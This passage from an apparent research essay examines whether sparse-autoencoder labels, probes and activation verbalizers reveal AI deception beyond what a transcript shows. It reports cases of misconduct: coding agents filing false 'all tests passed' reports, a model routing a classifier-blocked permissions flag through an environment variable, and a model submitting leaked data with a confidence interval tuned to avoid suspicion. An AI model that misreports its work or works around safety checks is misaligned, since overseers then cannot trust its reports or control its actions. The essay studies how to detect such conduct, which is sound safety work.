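The conduct effect of 0.10 may still help an auditor decide which transcripts to read first. On the calendar transcripts, the first feature fires three times as often on false reports as on true ones. If 1% of such reports are false, a report on which the feature fires has about a 3% chance of being false. That is far too weak to support an accusation, and the feature misses 85% of the false reports.

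Establishing an effect of this size also takes a fair number of transcripts. With 100 in each cell of the table, the 95% interval for the conduct effect runs from about 0.03 to 0.17. With 20 in each cell, it runs from about −0.06 to 0.26, so the feature might not respond to conduct at all. Auditors should publish all four rates as well as the averages, because a feature that fires only when the words and the conduct occur together would have two fairly high averages but be useless in the calendar example.

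### Conduct without the words

False reports about the calendar are the hardest of the four groups to produce. The simplest way to make a model deceive is to tell it to, but that puts words about deceit into the prompt. Researchers can instead create a motive without naming it, for example by giving the agent a test it cannot pass and a task that ends only when all tests pass. They would also have to check the agent's visible reasoning for words about deceit, since a feature may respond to them there even if the report contains none.

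With this approach, any false reports come from the model itself. They may be rare, and the runs that contain them may differ from the others in length, tone or difficulty. Alternatively, the tester can write the report in advance and change only the log, which keeps the texts almost identical. But then the model is reading someone else's false report, so the feature may merely recognise false reports, whoever wrote them. It seems sensible to start with the matched texts, because they are easy to produce, and to repeat the test on the model's own reports if the feature passes.

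A feature for the word "failed" will also look like a feature for deception if the log contains "2 failed" in every false case. Two more groups of transcripts would help tell them apart. In one, the tests fail and the agent admits it. In the other, the tests fail on the first run and pass on the second, so "All tests passed" is true. A feature for deception should not activate on either group.

Even with these controls, a careful reader could find the deception by comparing the report with the log. One experiment in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) removed this possibility. It used two differently trained models that both denied having a particular hidden goal. The denial was true for one model and a lie for the other. The transcripts had the same structure, with the reasoning left out. A probe on the activations separated the lies from the honest denials with an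 AUROC of 0.995.

This result comes from probes trained on a large collection of falsehoods, so it doesn't show that any single SAE feature could do the same. The two models may also differ in other ways that a probe could detect. Comparing a model's denial of its own goal with the same model's denial of a goal it doesn't have would remove those differences, but the text of the denials would then differ along with the goal. An SAE feature that passed both comparisons would be a much better candidate for the label "deception" than one that had only scored well on snippets.

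Researchers should also include several kinds of deception and report results for each separately. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that a single universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind of deception in hindsight improved it by 0.108. An average over kinds can be misleading for features too. An average rate of 0.15 could mean that a feature fires on 60% of false test reports and on none of three other kinds of deception. The label "false test reports" would then be quite useful, and better than "deception".

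### Deciding what counts as deceptive

If a language-model judge reads the transcripts to sort them into true and false reports, the text channel returns. Suppose a feature does not respond to conduct at all, but fires on 90% of transcripts with strongly suspicious wording and 50% of those with mildly suspicious wording. If the wording also influences the judge, the judge may label the first kind "deceptive" and the second "honest". The feature then appears to have a conduct effect of 0.40, when the true effect is zero.

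Researchers avoid this problem by relying on facts they fix in advance, such as the assigned role in the secret-role game and the test log for the coding agent. A trading agent's order history would similarly let them check its claim that it never placed a trade.

The record should show what the model did, because what it was told to do is a poor substitute. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a 2026 study of probes, a model plays a game with allies and rivals in which the true answer is known. When it follows an instruction to deceive, it gives false answers only to rivals. Probes trained to detect deceptive instructions did not consistently rank the model's lies above its truthful answers.

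A judge is sometimes unavoidable, but the set-up can limit its role. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave some software agents a hidden side task and others only the main task. A language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, labelled the steps that served the side task. Every step by an agent without a side task counted as honest, however it looked, so the judge could affect only the point at which misconduct was marked as beginning.

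A log can prove that a report is false, but not that the model knew it. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore restrict themselves to "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, and leave aside intent and statements that mislead while being true. They accept three kinds of evidence about belief:

- The context clearly states the truth, as a test log does.
- The model gives the true answer once the researchers remove whatever put pressure on it to say otherwise.
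- The model's training required it to learn the fact.

For the calendar, the log meets the first condition, but an agent can misread a long log. Researchers could show the model the same log again, without the task that rewards a pass, and ask how many tests failed. If it still answers "none", the original report was probably a mistake, and they should leave that transcript out of the comparison.

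## Comparing labels with what the transcript alone shows

Even if a feature passes all of these tests, its label is separate evidence only if it adds something to what an auditor would conclude from the transcript alone. For example, when a "deception" feature fires on a false test report, the log above the report may already reveal the lie.

Researchers use the term "privileged information" for what a label adds to the transcript. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as information that someone can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not through black-box access such as prompting. This standard is strict because it also excludes whatever an auditor could learn by asking the model more questions. An auditor with a finished transcript can start with a weaker standard and ask what the label adds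 to that transcript.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives a precise version. Let *A*(*π*) be the set of statements that are true of a model's run *π*, and let *X*(*π*) be whatever a monitor reads from that run. A reading *x* settles only the statements that are true in every run that would have produced it:

$$A_X(x) = \bigcap\, \{A(\pi') : X(\pi') = x\}$$

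A monitor that reads both the transcript and the activations can outperform one that reads only the transcript just on statements that the transcript doesn't settle. The transcript shows whether the user asked for a script, but it often doesn't settle whether the model wants to keep the user from noticing something. The definition of privileged information assumes a reader who misses nothing, so a label can help real readers, who do miss things, without containing any privileged information.

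### A verbalizer against a text-only baseline

The most direct tests of this kind concern activation verbalizers, which describe a model's activations in words. Li and colleagues tested two methods on Llama 3.1 8B, with a copy of the model as the verbalizer. Patchscopes needs no training. It inserts one token's activation into the copy, which then completes a prompt about it. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) fine-tunes the copy to answer questions and gives it one layer's activations for every token.

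The task was to name something related to a subject in the text. For example, if the target model had read about the United States and the question concerned its currency, the right answer was "dollar". The baseline was an ordinary Llama that read the original text and the question but received no activations.

| Question | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
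| A food's country | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| An athlete's position | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| A product's company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| A star's constellation | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |

LIT did better than the baseline on the two questions about athletes and worse on the one about food. With another model, Ministral 8B, the text-only baseline averaged 0.68, LIT 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. Patchscopes did badly even though the researchers scored it generously, inserting the activation at every layer of the copy in turn and counting the result as correct if any output contained the answer.

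The tie means that the task can't distinguish a verbalizer that reads the target's knowledge of currencies from one that picks up only "United States" and supplies the currency from its own training. LIT still needed the activations to identify the country, since it had no other source for it. Someone who saw only LIT's score of 0.64 could easily have assumed that it was reading the target's knowledge.

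### Recovering the text first

Activations can contain enough of the input text for a verbalizer to answer questions by recovering that text. Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. An ordinary Llama model then answered questions using only the reconstructed text.

When the reconstruction used the activations of all the tokens, Llama scored 0.82 on currencies and 0.59 on foods, and its average over the six questions was again 0.64. Reconstructions from a single token's activation were poorer, and the best version averaged about 0.3, somewhat below Patchscopes. These results show that a verbalizer could succeed by this route, which researchers call text inversion, but not that LIT does so.

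In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), one model turns the activation into text, and a second answers questions from that text alone. People can check the text before they trust an answer, but the second model can't use any information in the activation that the text leaves out.

### When the two models know different things

Li and colleagues tested whether a verbalizer's output reflects information in the target model or in the verbalizer itself. They fine-tuned the target on biographies of invented people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. The verbalizer was never given the biographies.

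In one version, the attributes fitted the person's name, so a guess from the name would often be right. LIT named the correct country 72% of the time, but only 3% of the time after the researchers shuffled the attributes between people. The verbalizer's answers on the shuffled version matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned, which suggests it was guessing from the names. When the names and attributes were made up, LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on all six attributes.

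Li and colleagues then reversed the arrangement, using a verbalizer that had learned the fantasy biographies and a target that had not. A faithful translation of the target's activations would have scored zero. LIT's scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.45 depending on the attribute and averaged 0.27, compared with 0.24 when both models had learned the biographies. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so lucky guesses account for part of both averages. Even so, an auditor who saw only the answers couldn't have told whether the target knew anything about these people.

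The experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. But the results suggest that in an audit, a verbalizer trained on many stories about AI systems escaping control might add "to avoid detection" to a description of a blocked action because such stories usually include that motive.

### Secrets that the text does not contain

Later verbalizers have done better on tests that a reader with only the text can't pass. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers to answer arbitrary questions about activations. They used about a million training examples, including questions about hidden system prompts, yes-or-no questions about texts, and predictions of the words before or after a passage.

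One test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The researchers gave the oracle activations from prompts that didn't contain the word and asked it for the word, so reconstructing the prompt wouldn't have helped. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, although its training had included no activations from fine-tuned models. It may have succeeded partly because its training had covered the word "moon", whereas LIT's had not covered the fantasy names and foods.

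In another test, the model received an extra instruction encoded in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. A reader could decode the instruction from the prompt in seconds, although Karvonen and colleagues count it among the secrets that nobody can recover from the prompt alone. The secret words are therefore better evidence of privileged information.

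The oracles were also compared with text-based methods. The strongest of these had the model continue a user's message that began "The secret is". The oracles matched or beat the best text-based method on two of the three secret-keeping tasks and did worse on the third.

A cleaner control keeps the text the same and changes the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied a verbalizer to three fine-tuned versions of one model, each concealing a different word. The verbalizer gave a different answer for each version, although all three processed the same text. Someone reading only the text would have had no basis for giving more than one answer. Karvonen and colleagues similarly subtracted the original model's activations from those of a fine-tuned version on the same prompt. The oracle used the difference to identify a model trained on risky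 financial advice, although the prompt was innocuous.

Verbalizers can convey privileged information, but not reliably. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) list invented details and vague answers among the main faults of activation oracles. They asked an oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when given activations from only the last token, and 2.10 when given the last 50, which was higher than the original model scored when it read the full text. Yet they conclude that in many settings people can get the same insight by reading the model's visible reasoning.

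Bauer and colleagues improved the oracles partly by training them on questions that are hard to answer by text inversion. A language model split another model's reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. This change alone raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where zero is chance.

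Asking the same question repeatedly helps filter out invented answers. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per item and kept only the items on which at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items remained. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that for free-text answers, agreement over twenty samples gave the best-calibrated confidence. It is harder to interpret an oracle's failure to mention a concept. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activation from whether the oracle can put it into words.

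### The right conversation with the wrong detail

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a verbalizer that is trained without any correct descriptions to learn from. Anthropic trains one copy of Claude to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A description counts as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

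Denamganaï tested whether this objective makes the descriptions true in detail, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B. The NLA's own second half rebuilt an activation from each of two descriptions, and the description whose activation came closer to the original won. The real description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other conversations, but only 60.2% against versions with a single claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". The 95% interval for that second result runs from 47% to 73%, so it is compatible with chance.

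Changing one claim in the description increased the angle between the rebuilt and the original activation by 0.06 degrees on average. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, and substituting a description of another conversation increased it by 23.86 degrees. Training therefore strongly rewards the verbalizer for describing the right conversation, but barely rewards it for choosing the right word where two similar words would fit.

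The sample was only 35 conversations, and Denamganaï had to assume that the NLA's original descriptions were true. The claims were about the content of the conversation, so a person with the transcript could probably have settled most of them, but Denamganaï has not yet run that comparison. Claims about what a model intends may fare better or worse. In an audit, though, the important difference is often just as small, such as the one word that separates "works around the check" from "secretly works around the check."

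### From verbalizers to SAE labels

An explainer writes an SAE label before the transcript exists, so the label can't paraphrase the transcript or invent details about it, and its wording doesn't change to suit the auditor's question. The scores from the verbalizer experiments therefore don't transfer to labels.

The selection of labels can still convey the transcript's text. Which features fire depends on the activations, and the inversion experiment showed how much of the input activations can retain. If the features that fire on a transcript are labelled "shell scripts", "permissions" and "blocked requests", the list is accurate but only summarizes the text. The labelled features in the *Pando* experiments had a similar problem because they mainly reflected the facts in the question.

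Mismatched knowledge is also a problem for labels, but it arises earlier, when the explainer writes the label. The explainer can fill gaps from its own knowledge, as a verbalizer can when it describes an activation. In both cases, the auditor may attribute a word to the audited model that came from the explainer or verbalizer.

One possible solution is to use the audited model as its own explainer. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B from the features' directions. A language model rated how similar the descriptions were to Neuronpedia's labels. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 on its own features, while the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 64. The researchers take this as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own internals.

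Much of that gap may come from the two models' different coordinate systems. After the researchers trained a mapping between them, the larger model's score rose to 74. The smaller model kept a clearer lead, 50 to 34, on whole activations, which the researchers scored by simulation. In the feature experiment, the correct answers were labels that an explainer had written from text, so a model with a perfect score would reproduce that explainer's judgement, including any word that the passages didn't support.

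### A control with borrowed labels

An auditor can measure what labels add by giving the same question to three groups of readers:

1. One group sees the transcript alone.
2. Another sees the transcript with the real labels beside the tokens where the features fired.
3. The last sees the transcript with labels borrowed from features that did not fire, in the same places.

The readers can be people or language models, as long as no reader sees the same transcript twice. Each reader estimates the probability of a claim that the researchers know to be true or false, for example that the model is concealing a goal.

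Borrowed labels are necessary because an alarming word can make a reader look harder at a suspicious line, whichever feature the word came from. Zhong and colleagues call this kind of problem the elicitation confounder. In an invented example, readers reach an AUROC of 0.70 with the transcript alone, 0.78 with the real labels and 0.76 with borrowed ones. The real labels seem to add 0.08, but borrowed labels add 0.06 even though they are wrong. The borrowed labels should sound as alarming as the real ones, because labels about semicolons would be too easy to beat, as they are in scoring.

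Parrack and colleagues made part of this comparison using probes instead of labels. According to Denamganaï, they measured how much a monitor improved when it also saw a probe's scores. The improvement was weak overall, and the scores made the monitor worse on the one dataset where the visible text was enough to determine the truth.

The control needs cases that the transcript alone can't settle. If every false report follows a log that contradicts it, a careful group that sees only the transcript will score close to 1, and the labels can hardly improve on that. Denamganaï proposes steering a model towards a different persona while it reads an unchanged transcript. This produces two internal states for the same text, so someone who reads only the transcript can do no better than chance at telling them apart. Researchers would have to confirm that the steering had changed the model's state,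 for instance by checking its continuations. For SAE labels, they should also avoid steering along the tested feature's decoder direction, because that would tend to make the feature fire whatever the model's state.

### The blocked permissions flag

The permissions episode in the Mythos Preview system card is useful for comparing labels with the transcript, because secrecy-related features fired on a comment that didn't mention concealment. When the safety classifier blocked a flag that skips permission checks, the model acknowledged that the classifier was right. It then planned to leave the flag out of the script, allow an environment variable to insert it, and tell the user in a comment to supply it at launch.

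Features related to evasion and policy violation also fired as the model wrote the comment, and Anthropic points out that the text mentioned neither. The classifier blocked the workaround too, and the model then wrote a clean script.

The comment alone may look innocent, but someone reading the transcript would also have seen the blocked attempt and the model's acknowledgement, and would almost certainly have called the plan a workaround and probably an evasion of the rule. The features may have been responding to that same earlier text, which was in the model's context when it wrote the comment. The labels for evasion and policy violation therefore probably add little to the transcript in this case.

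Many readers wouldn't have chosen the label "secrecy", because the comment openly tells the user about the flag. The activations may have contained something about concealment that the text did not, perhaps about getting the flag past the classifier. Or the label may be too broad for a feature that responds to any attempt to get around a check.

The verbalizer's account was much more favorable to the model and included the phrase "deferring the flag to the user is the right call". A text-only reader could also have reached this view, since the comment leaves the decision to the user. Anthropic took the verbalizer's reading from the point where the classifier first blocked the model, while the secrecy features fired later, during the comment. The two readings therefore don't necessarily conflict, and neither directly confirms the other.

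Anthropic warns that verbalizers may produce invented details, but regards a concept as solidly supported if it appears consistently in the verbalizer's output, especially across several tokens. Consistency helps rule out random inventions, but is less useful against an invented explanation that the verbalizer produces whenever a certain kind of situation comes up. Anthropic made this verbalizer from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, so the two models' outputs probably reflect many of the same assumptions about what a legitimate request looks like.

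The account of the episode includes no comparison with a text-only reader, though one would take little effort to run. Several people could read the transcript up to the end of the comment, then describe what the model was doing and whether it seemed to consider this legitimate. If most of them mentioned secrecy unprompted, the label would be redundant. If none did, the label might carry privileged information and would be worth testing on other episodes.

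Another episode in the system card shows that how much the labels add to the visible text can vary within one transcript. The model was not supposed to read certain database records, but an overly broad search returned the answer to its task. It submitted the leaked value with a confidence interval that it had widened to look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features related to avoiding suspicion fired at this point, but the model's visible reasoning had already revealed the motive.

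The transcript alone doesn't establish whether the model made the earlier search too broad on purpose, but the feature activations provide some evidence. No concerning features were active during that search, which Anthropic takes as a sign that it was an accident. This evidence is weak, because features often fail to activate on what their labels describe.

Anthropic comes closer to a text comparison in its study of test awareness in Mythos Preview. It removed scenarios that mention testing, then graded the model's responses and the verbalizer's descriptions separately. About 7.6% of turns showed awareness of a test, and in most of those the model hadn't written anything about it. But even when the model writes nothing about a test, the scenario may make any reader suspect one. Rates were especially high when the model faced a shutdown or had great autonomy in a high-stakes situation, and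 such scenarios may well look staged to a person too. The study lacks a comparison with readers who judge from the transcript whether the scenario looks like a test.

### Counting the same evidence twice

An invented example shows how far an auditor can go wrong. The question is whether a model that got round a check was trying to hide this from the user. Call that *H*, the behaviour in the transcript *B*, and the firing of a feature labelled "secrecy" *L*. The auditor should update the odds as follows:

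$$\frac{P(H \mid B, L)}{P(\neg H \mid B, L)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(B \mid H)}{P(B \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(L \mid H, B)}{P(L \mid \neg H, B)}$$

Suppose the odds that the model was hiding something start at 1 to 4, a probability of 0.20. The behaviour is six times as likely if the model was hiding something, so observing it raises the odds to 3 to 2, a probability of 0.60. How much the label adds depends on the last fraction, which compares only episodes with the same behaviour.

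Suppose the feature fires in 50% of all episodes with hiding and 10% of all episodes without it. An auditor who treats the label as independent of the transcript multiplies the odds of 1.5 by 5 and gets 7.5, a probability of 0.88. But if, among episodes with this behaviour, the feature fires in 60% of those with hiding and 50% of those without, the correct multiplier is 1.2, which gives odds of 1.8 and a probability of 0.64.

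| | Multiplier for the label | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | none | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Label treated as independent | 5 | 7.5 | 0.88 |
| Label compared within the same behaviour | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.64 |

A cluster of similar features makes the mistake worse. If three secrecy features fire and the auditor multiplies by 5 for each, the odds become 187.5 and the probability exceeds 0.99. If the second and third always fire together with the first, they add no evidence, and the probability is still 0.64. The multiplier of 1.2 is specific to this behaviour. The same label could justify a much larger multiplier on a transcript that looks entirely innocent.

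### Redundant evidence as a filter

Someone who monitors millions of transcripts might object that this standard is too strict. Nobody can read them all, but an SAE can score every token. A label that only repeats what a careful reader would find is still valuable when no careful reader is available, and it may also flag what a hurried reader overlooks. If a reader misses 20% of the bad transcripts and a feature misses 50%, the two together miss only 10%, provided that their misses are independent.

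The objection is right about monitoring, but the benefit depends on which transcripts the feature and the reader each miss. If the feature misses every transcript that the reader misses, the combined rate stays at 20%. Text monitors can also run on little compute. Denamganaï cites work in which small trained text monitors were among the best for the compute they used, so a feature should have to do better than such a monitor, not just better than reading nothing.

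Using a feature to find a transcript is also different from using its label to confirm what the transcript shows. Suppose a secrecy feature flags an episode, as in the pipeline for Mythos Preview, and a reviewer reads it and concludes that the model got around a check. The feature has saved the reviewer a long search. If the reviewer then cites the label as further support for that conclusion, the label should get the small multiplier, unless a control with borrowed labels has justified a larger one.

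## Why activation patterns do not reveal a feature's effect

Even if a "secrecy" label beats the borrowed labels, and so gives readers information that isn't in the transcript, it describes only when the feature fires. A claim about behaviour concerns what the feature's decoder direction does downstream. A feature could fire during every lie but have no effect on later layers, or affect only the tense of the next verb.

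### Intervention attribution

Researchers usually find features by observation, for instance by comparing average activations between two groups of texts, and then use them in interventions such as steering and ablation. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, ask whether the observations determine what the interventions will do. They describe an intervention's effect by its intervention attribution:

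$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top\, \nabla F(H)\big]$$

- *H* stands for the model's activations at the SAE's layer, over all the tokens of a prompt except the first.
- Δ(*H*) is the edit, meaning the numbers that the intervention adds to *H*. Steering adds the same multiple of the decoder direction on every prompt. Ablation subtracts whatever the feature contributes, so the edit is large where the feature fires strongly and zero where it is silent.
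- *F*(*H*) is the output of interest, expressed as one number. Guo and colleagues use the log-probability of the right answer.
- ∇*F*(*H*) is the gradient, which gives the rate at which *F* changes as each number in *H* increases.
- The symbol ⊤ means that each number in the edit multiplies the matching number in the gradient, and the products are then added up.
- 𝔼 is the average over prompts.

In an invented example, a feature has the decoder direction (0.6, 0.8) and fires at 5 on one prompt. Ablating it there makes the edit (−3, −4). If the gradient of *F* is (0.2, −0.1), the ablation should change *F* by about (−3)(0.2) + (−4)(−0.1) = −0.2. On a second prompt the feature does not fire, so the edit is zero and the attribution averaged over both prompts is −0.1. If the gradient on the first prompt were (−0.2, 0.1) instead, the average would be +0.1, although the feature would fire on the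 same text at the same strength and get the same label.

Anyone who has the model's weights can compute the gradient with one backward pass per prompt. Choosing *F* for an audit is harder. For the coding agent that reports on the calendar program, *F* could be the log-probability of "All tests passed" minus that of "Two tests failed", given a log with two failures. The attribution for a "deception" feature would then estimate how far ablating it shifts the model towards or away from the false report. The calculation doesn't depend on the feature's label or on anyone's interpretation of it, but whoever chooses *F* still decides which words count as the lie.

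### Two outputs that fit the same data

Observations can leave the gradient completely open. Suppose that a model has only two activations, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and that *x*₂ is zero on every prompt anyone has tried. Two different formulas for the output then fit the data equally well:

| | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Output if *F* = *x*₁ | Output if *F* = *x*₁ + 5*x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
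| Prompt B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Prompt C | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Prompt C after a unit push on *x*₂ | 3 | 1 | 3 | 8 |

The gradient is (1, 0) under one formula and (1, 5) under the other, so a push of (0, 1) changes the output by 0 or 5. Replacing 5 with −5 fits the three prompts just as well, but the same push then lowers the output by 5. We therefore can't determine the size or sign of the effect from the data.

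Guo and colleagues prove the general version. If an edit, on average, moves activations at least partly outside the directions in which the observed activations vary, then the same observations are compatible with any attribution, from very negative to very positive. This holds for every statistic computed from activations and outputs alone, including correlations, group differences and probe coefficients. The paper doesn't test verbal labels, but the argument seems to apply to them too, because an explainer would receive the same snippets with the same tokens marked under either formula and so would have no reason to write a different label.

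The proof assumes that nothing else is known about *F*, so one can always add an arbitrary slope in an unobserved direction. A real model has one definite *F*, and its gradient determines the feature's effect. How much the proof matters in practice also depends on how many directions the data cover. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only with others that shared their task, answer and length, which left groups of at most eleven. Eleven prompts can differ in at most ten directions, while the activations have thousands of coordinates. About 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed directions. A labelling corpus has far more passages and would cover many more directions, so the result doesn't show that a large corpus leaves every feature's effect undetermined.

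When features rise and fall together, it may be impossible to tell from activations which one affects the output, even in a large corpus. In one of the paper's examples, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are always equal and the output is *x*₂. This means *x*₁ predicts the output perfectly, but changing *x*₁ alone has no effect. The same could be true of a "concealment" feature that always fired together with another feature that caused the conduct. An auditor who looked only at the concealment feature would find a strong association with the conduct and might wrongly expect ablating the feature to stop it.

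### Predictions against real edits

Guo and colleagues used GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with one SAE at one layer. The eleven tasks have short, known answers, such as a country's capital, an antonym, the last letter of a word or the sum of two numbers. The researchers used about 7,000 prompts to pick candidate features with FDFI, a ranking method that uses only observations, and used another 1,755 for testing.

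The researchers compared the gradient with an observational method, a linear probe. The probe is a straight line that predicts the model's output from how far the activations at the prompt's last token point along the feature's decoder direction. Multiplying the line's slope by the size of the edit gives the probe's predicted change. The researchers then zeroed one feature at a time and compared both predictions with the actual change in the answer's log-probability. The table shows how often each prediction had the right sign and how well it correlated with the actual change within a task.

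| Model | Sign, gradient | Sign, probe | Correlation, gradient | Correlation, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probe predicted the right sign only 17% to 35% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, but much of this shortfall comes from how the researchers counted predictions of zero. The probe reads only the last token, where many features never fire. For those features it predicts no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. They also fitted probes to averages over all the tokens, which nearly removed this problem. The changes these probes implied still had the opposite sign to the attribution for about 34% to 54% of features on GPT-2 and the Gemma models, and for about 16% on Llama, where only 23 cases were available.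 The correlations for the Gemma models also show that the gradient predicts signs better than sizes.

For example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI ranked feature 102779 first of the 39 features it selected for this task, but ablating it raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating feature 99439, which ranked 23rd, raised it to 0.403, although this edit was only a quarter as large. Predictions from the gradient were close to the actual changes for both features. In the study's units, the predicted change was 0.012 for feature 102779 and the actual change was 0.015. For feature 99439, the predicted change was 0.224 and the actual change was 0.201.

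The second feature had been suppressing the right answer, which nobody could have learned from a label about languages or countries, for example. The effect was smaller on two other prompts, where "Arabic" for Lebanon rose from 0.448 to 0.462 and "Italian" for Italy rose from 0.622 to 0.629. Guo and colleagues chose this case after seeing their overall results, and their selection rule allowed only tasks where attribution had done better than FDFI, so the case illustrates the difference but doesn't show how common it is.

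In a fairer comparison, the researchers used each method to select sets of up to ten features on some prompts, then ablated those sets on others. Sets chosen by attribution changed the answer's log-probability more than sets chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had a larger effect than sets chosen by the difference between group means in 24 of the 28, although those two methods tied on average on Gemma 2 2B. The study of the secret-role game used group means to rank features for insider trading. Attribution's sets had a larger effect than FDFI's in 23 combinations, but the uncertainty was too large to separate the two methods overall.

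### Where the gradient stops working

A gradient describes the effect of a very small edit, but interventions are often large. For steering steps of a quarter of a standard deviation, gradient-based attribution matched the measured effect almost perfectly, while the probe's slope was typically 130 to 400 times too large. These steps changed the probability of the answer by less than a tenth of a percent, so attribution's accuracy here mostly confirms that the gradient was computed correctly.

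The approximation was fairly accurate when the researchers pushed each feature's direction by as much as its highest observed activation. Among the features FDFI selected, the measured effect differed from the attribution by more than half in 4% to 24% of cases, depending on the model. When they pushed five times as far, it differed by that much in 65% to 74% of cases. Templeton and colleagues also forced their secrecy feature to five times its maximum, so a gradient taken at ordinary strength would predict their result poorly.

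A toy case from the paper shows how the error arises. An activation *x* is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the rest, and the output is *x*²/4. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 1, so the first-order estimate is that setting *x* to zero lowers the output by 2, but the output falls by only 1, from 1 to 0. A straight line through the two observed points gives the correct answer here because ablation moves the activation to a value already in the data. Running the ablation is the surest way to learn its effect, and gradients are most useful for deciding which of many thousands of ablations to run.

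None of the eleven tasks involves a goal. Each has a right answer of a word or a number, so *F* is easy to define, but concealment may extend over a long transcript in which no single word reveals it. Guo and colleagues also leave open whether a feature is the only mechanism behind a behaviour, or a necessary one. A large attribution would show that the output is sensitive to the feature in that setting, but not that the feature represents an aim.

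### Whether interpretable SAEs steer better

Even if a label can't establish a feature's effect, features with good labels might still tend to be more useful. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* by training 90 SAEs for three language models, using five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with detection scores, using the same language model as explainer and scorer. To measure usefulness, they steered the model with about a hundred features from each SAE, and a language-model judge gave the resulting text three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low whenever any one of them is low.

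Kendall's *τ* between the SAEs' rankings for interpretability and for steering was 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. A *τ* of 1 means that two rankings agree completely, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, a *τ* of 0.30 means that the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no link. The link was strongest among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, where *τ* was 0.54. Among those with 520 or more, *τ* was slightly negative but compatible with zero.

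Both scores depend on language models as judges, and a shared method can inflate a correlation, so the true link may be weaker still. The comparison is also between whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether features with high label scores steer better than those with low scores in the same SAE, which an auditor with a single "deception" feature would want to know.

Wang and colleagues then selected features by their effect on the output. They amplified one feature at a time and measured how much this sharpened or flattened the model's probabilities for its most likely next tokens. Selecting the features with the largest change in either direction raised the average steering score from 0.13 to 0.33 on Gemma 2 2B, and from 0.14 to 0.29 on Gemma 2 9B. These scores are still low on a scale that goes up to 2, and keeping the best-performing subset for each SAE probably inflates the gain.

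They correlated interpretability with each SAE's percentage improvement in steering after selecting the features that steer best. The correlation was −0.07, with an interval that includes zero, which shows that more interpretable SAEs don't benefit more from selection. They conclude from this that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears among the selected features. The correlation doesn't establish that, because an SAE that already steered well has less room to improve in percentage terms.

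### Labels from the output side

An explainer can work from the tokens that a feature makes more or less likely, instead of from snippets. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways of finding these tokens.

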